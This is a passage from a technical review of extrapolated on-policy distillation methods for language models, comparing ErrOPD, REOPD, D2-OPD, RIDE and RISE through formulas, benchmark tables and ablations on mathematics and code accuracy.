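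The same thing happens to a teacher's mistakes. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) fine-tuned teachers to end a list one item early in about 20% of answers, an error that their students almost never made. At $\lambda = 1.4$, the target makes this error 47% of the time if the reference makes it 1% of the time, and 69% of the time if the reference makes it 0.1% of the time, because errors that are rarer in the reference have a larger log-ratio.

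Students do not always reach that target, since an update to a token depends on how often the student writes it. Over 42 training steps at $\lambda = 1$, the error hardly spread in any of six model pairs. At $\lambda = 1.4$ five pairs were unaffected, but in a student with 0.8 billion parameters the error rate rose by 23.6 points on average (confidence interval 0 to 70). In Qwen3 students that already made the error in as few as 0.11% of answers, it spread even at $\lambda = 1$.

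*REOPD* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives each token its own extrapolation strength to keep extreme log-ratios from dominating training. The strength is 1 plus the product of a batch coefficient of at most 1 and a token weight between 0 and 1. The weight is close to 1 when the student and the teacher give the token nearly the same probability, and it falls quickly as the probabilities diverge. With the paper's settings, it is 0.51 when the teacher's probability is 1.1 times the student's and under 0.001 when it is 1.35 times the student's. Extrapolation therefore applies almost entirely to tokens where the student already closely matches the teacher.

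They repeated Yang and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3 4B. On mathematics the student scored 46.3% with imitation, 47.5% with a fixed strength $\lambda$ of 1.25 and 47.7% with REOPD. On code the scores were 62.6%, 61.7% and 63.5%, in the same order. The best fixed strength was 1.25 for mathematics and 1.5 for code, and REOPD came within half a point of the best fixed value in each of their four settings. Differences that small are well within the noise. The ablation is more informative, because removing the token weight lowered accuracy on mathematics to 43.4%, below plain imitation. With the weight, the average strength late in training was about 1.8, without visible harm.

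### Direction and distance

In ExOPD, the distance between the target and the teacher depends on both $\lambda$ and the size of the log-ratios, so the same $\lambda$ can move the target slightly at one prefix and far at another. *D2-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) proves that even when the average error in the log-ratios, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, is arbitrarily small, it can still move any chosen share of the target's probability to tokens that the teacher almost never writes.

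The method sets the direction and strength separately. The direction is a weighted average of the teacher's log-ratios against its own reference and against the student's starting model, with more weight on whichever of those two models is closer to the teacher. The method moves along that direction, among the teacher's 16 most probable tokens, until the target's KL divergence from the teacher reaches a fixed limit or the strength reaches a cap of 19 (equivalent to $\lambda = 20$ with a single reference). The usual KL limit of 1 is loose, since it lets a token with a probability of 1% rise to about 36%.

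The table shows average accuracy on the mathematics competitions AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Each student started as an untuned pretrained model. In the last row, the student's starting model replaced the teacher's own reference, which was not available.

| Teacher and student | Student at the start | Imitation | ExOPD | Direct-OPD | D2-OPD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B to 4B | 19.6 | 27.6 | 32.1 | 34.1 | 47.2 | 77.8 |
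| Qwen3 4B to 1.7B | 4.8 | 14.2 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 22.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B to 8B | 27.4 | 38.9 | 33.8 | 44.5 | 46.3 | 78.4 |

ExOPD beat imitation in the two rows where it subtracted the teacher's own reference and lost by 5 points in the last row, where it subtracted a smaller model. This fits the case for reward correction, but D2-OPD gained 7 points in the last row using the same mismatched direction. The direction was still useful there, and ExOPD probably lost because it moved too far along it. In the first row, D2-OPD scored 45.1 with the student as the only reference and 44.3 with the teacher's own reference, so the choice of reference hardly mattered once the distance was limited.

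ExOPD's score in the first setting depended heavily on the strength $\lambda$. It was 26.1 at $\lambda = 1$, 32.1 at 1.25 and 23.3 at 2. The run at $\lambda = 1$ has the same objective as the imitation run that scored 27.6, so a gap of a point or two between single runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

However, the limit on distance explains only part of D2-OPD's lead. Without it, the score fell from 47.2 to 43.3, still 11 points above ExOPD. Dropping the extrapolation lowered the score much further, to 34.2. The remaining advantage over ExOPD may come from excluding tokens outside the teacher's top 16, or from a loss that weights tokens by the target's probabilities instead of the student's. The best limit also varied between settings. In the last row, raising it from 1 to 16 improved the score from 43.2 to 48.5.

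### Extrapolating hidden states

A log-ratio measures how tuning changed a model's output. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead extrapolates the change in the model's hidden states. For each token of the student's response, its method, RIDE, computes the hidden states of the teacher and its reference at every layer. It trains the student's hidden states toward the teacher's plus $\lambda - 1$ times the difference between the teacher's and the reference's. With $\lambda = 1$, the student is trained only to match the teacher's hidden states.

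The last layer turns hidden states into logits, and it weakens some directions much more than others. In one pair of models, the 512 weakest directions accounted for 80% of the change in hidden states but only 30% of the change in logits. A log-ratio therefore omits much of how tuning changed the network, though changes that don't affect the output probabilities cannot affect the implied reward.

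They tested four pairs in which the student was the teacher's own reference. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a set of older AMC problems, over three training runs. Both ExOPD and RIDE used $\lambda = 1.25$.

| Model | Student at the start | Teacher | Imitation | ExOPD | Matching hidden states | RIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
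| Qwen3 4B | 62.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 10.9 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 17.3 | 18.3 |

RIDE beat matching by 1.0 to 4.1 points. It beat the teacher by only 0.3 to 1.1 points, and scores varied by about a point between training runs, so it may be no better than the teacher. Changing the strength $\lambda$ had a similar effect as before. On the 1.5B model, single runs scored 54.3 at $\lambda = 1$, 55.4 at 1.25 and 52.4 at 2, so even RIDE lost accuracy at 2.

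A control on the same model replaced the true reference, the model from which tuning started, with a different model of the same architecture, keeping the size of the step the same. This gave 54.8, compared with 56.4 for the true reference, 55.0 for a random direction and 54.5 for plain matching. The true reference did best, but its lead is only one or two times the variation between runs. RIDE also needs a student with the same hidden-state size as the teacher, so it cannot transfer the shift between a small tuned model and its reference to a larger model.

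*RISE* (2026) applies the same idea to a model's own reinforcement learning, using the checkpoint from before an update as the reference. It can extrapolate either the weights or the log-probabilities. Extrapolating the weights produces an actual model, whose predictions at different positions are consistent with each other, while extrapolating the log-probabilities adjusts each position separately.

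ExOPD did worse than imitation on three of the four pairs above, although it used the correct reference and the strength that Yang and colleagues had found best. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute this to noise, because ExOPD estimates the log-ratio from one sampled token at a time and a larger $\lambda$ magnifies the error. On the 1.5B model, the estimate's variance was 12.6 times as high at $\lambda = 2$ as at 1. But their fitted formula gives a slightly lower variance at 1.25 than at 1, and ExOPD had already lost 3 points at 1.25. They measured the variance at the end of training, so noise may have mattered more earlier. Yang and colleagues also used 1,024 responses for each update, while Li, Chen and colleagues used 16. A single extreme log-ratio has far more influence in the smaller batch, but neither group varied the batch size to test whether this explains the difference.
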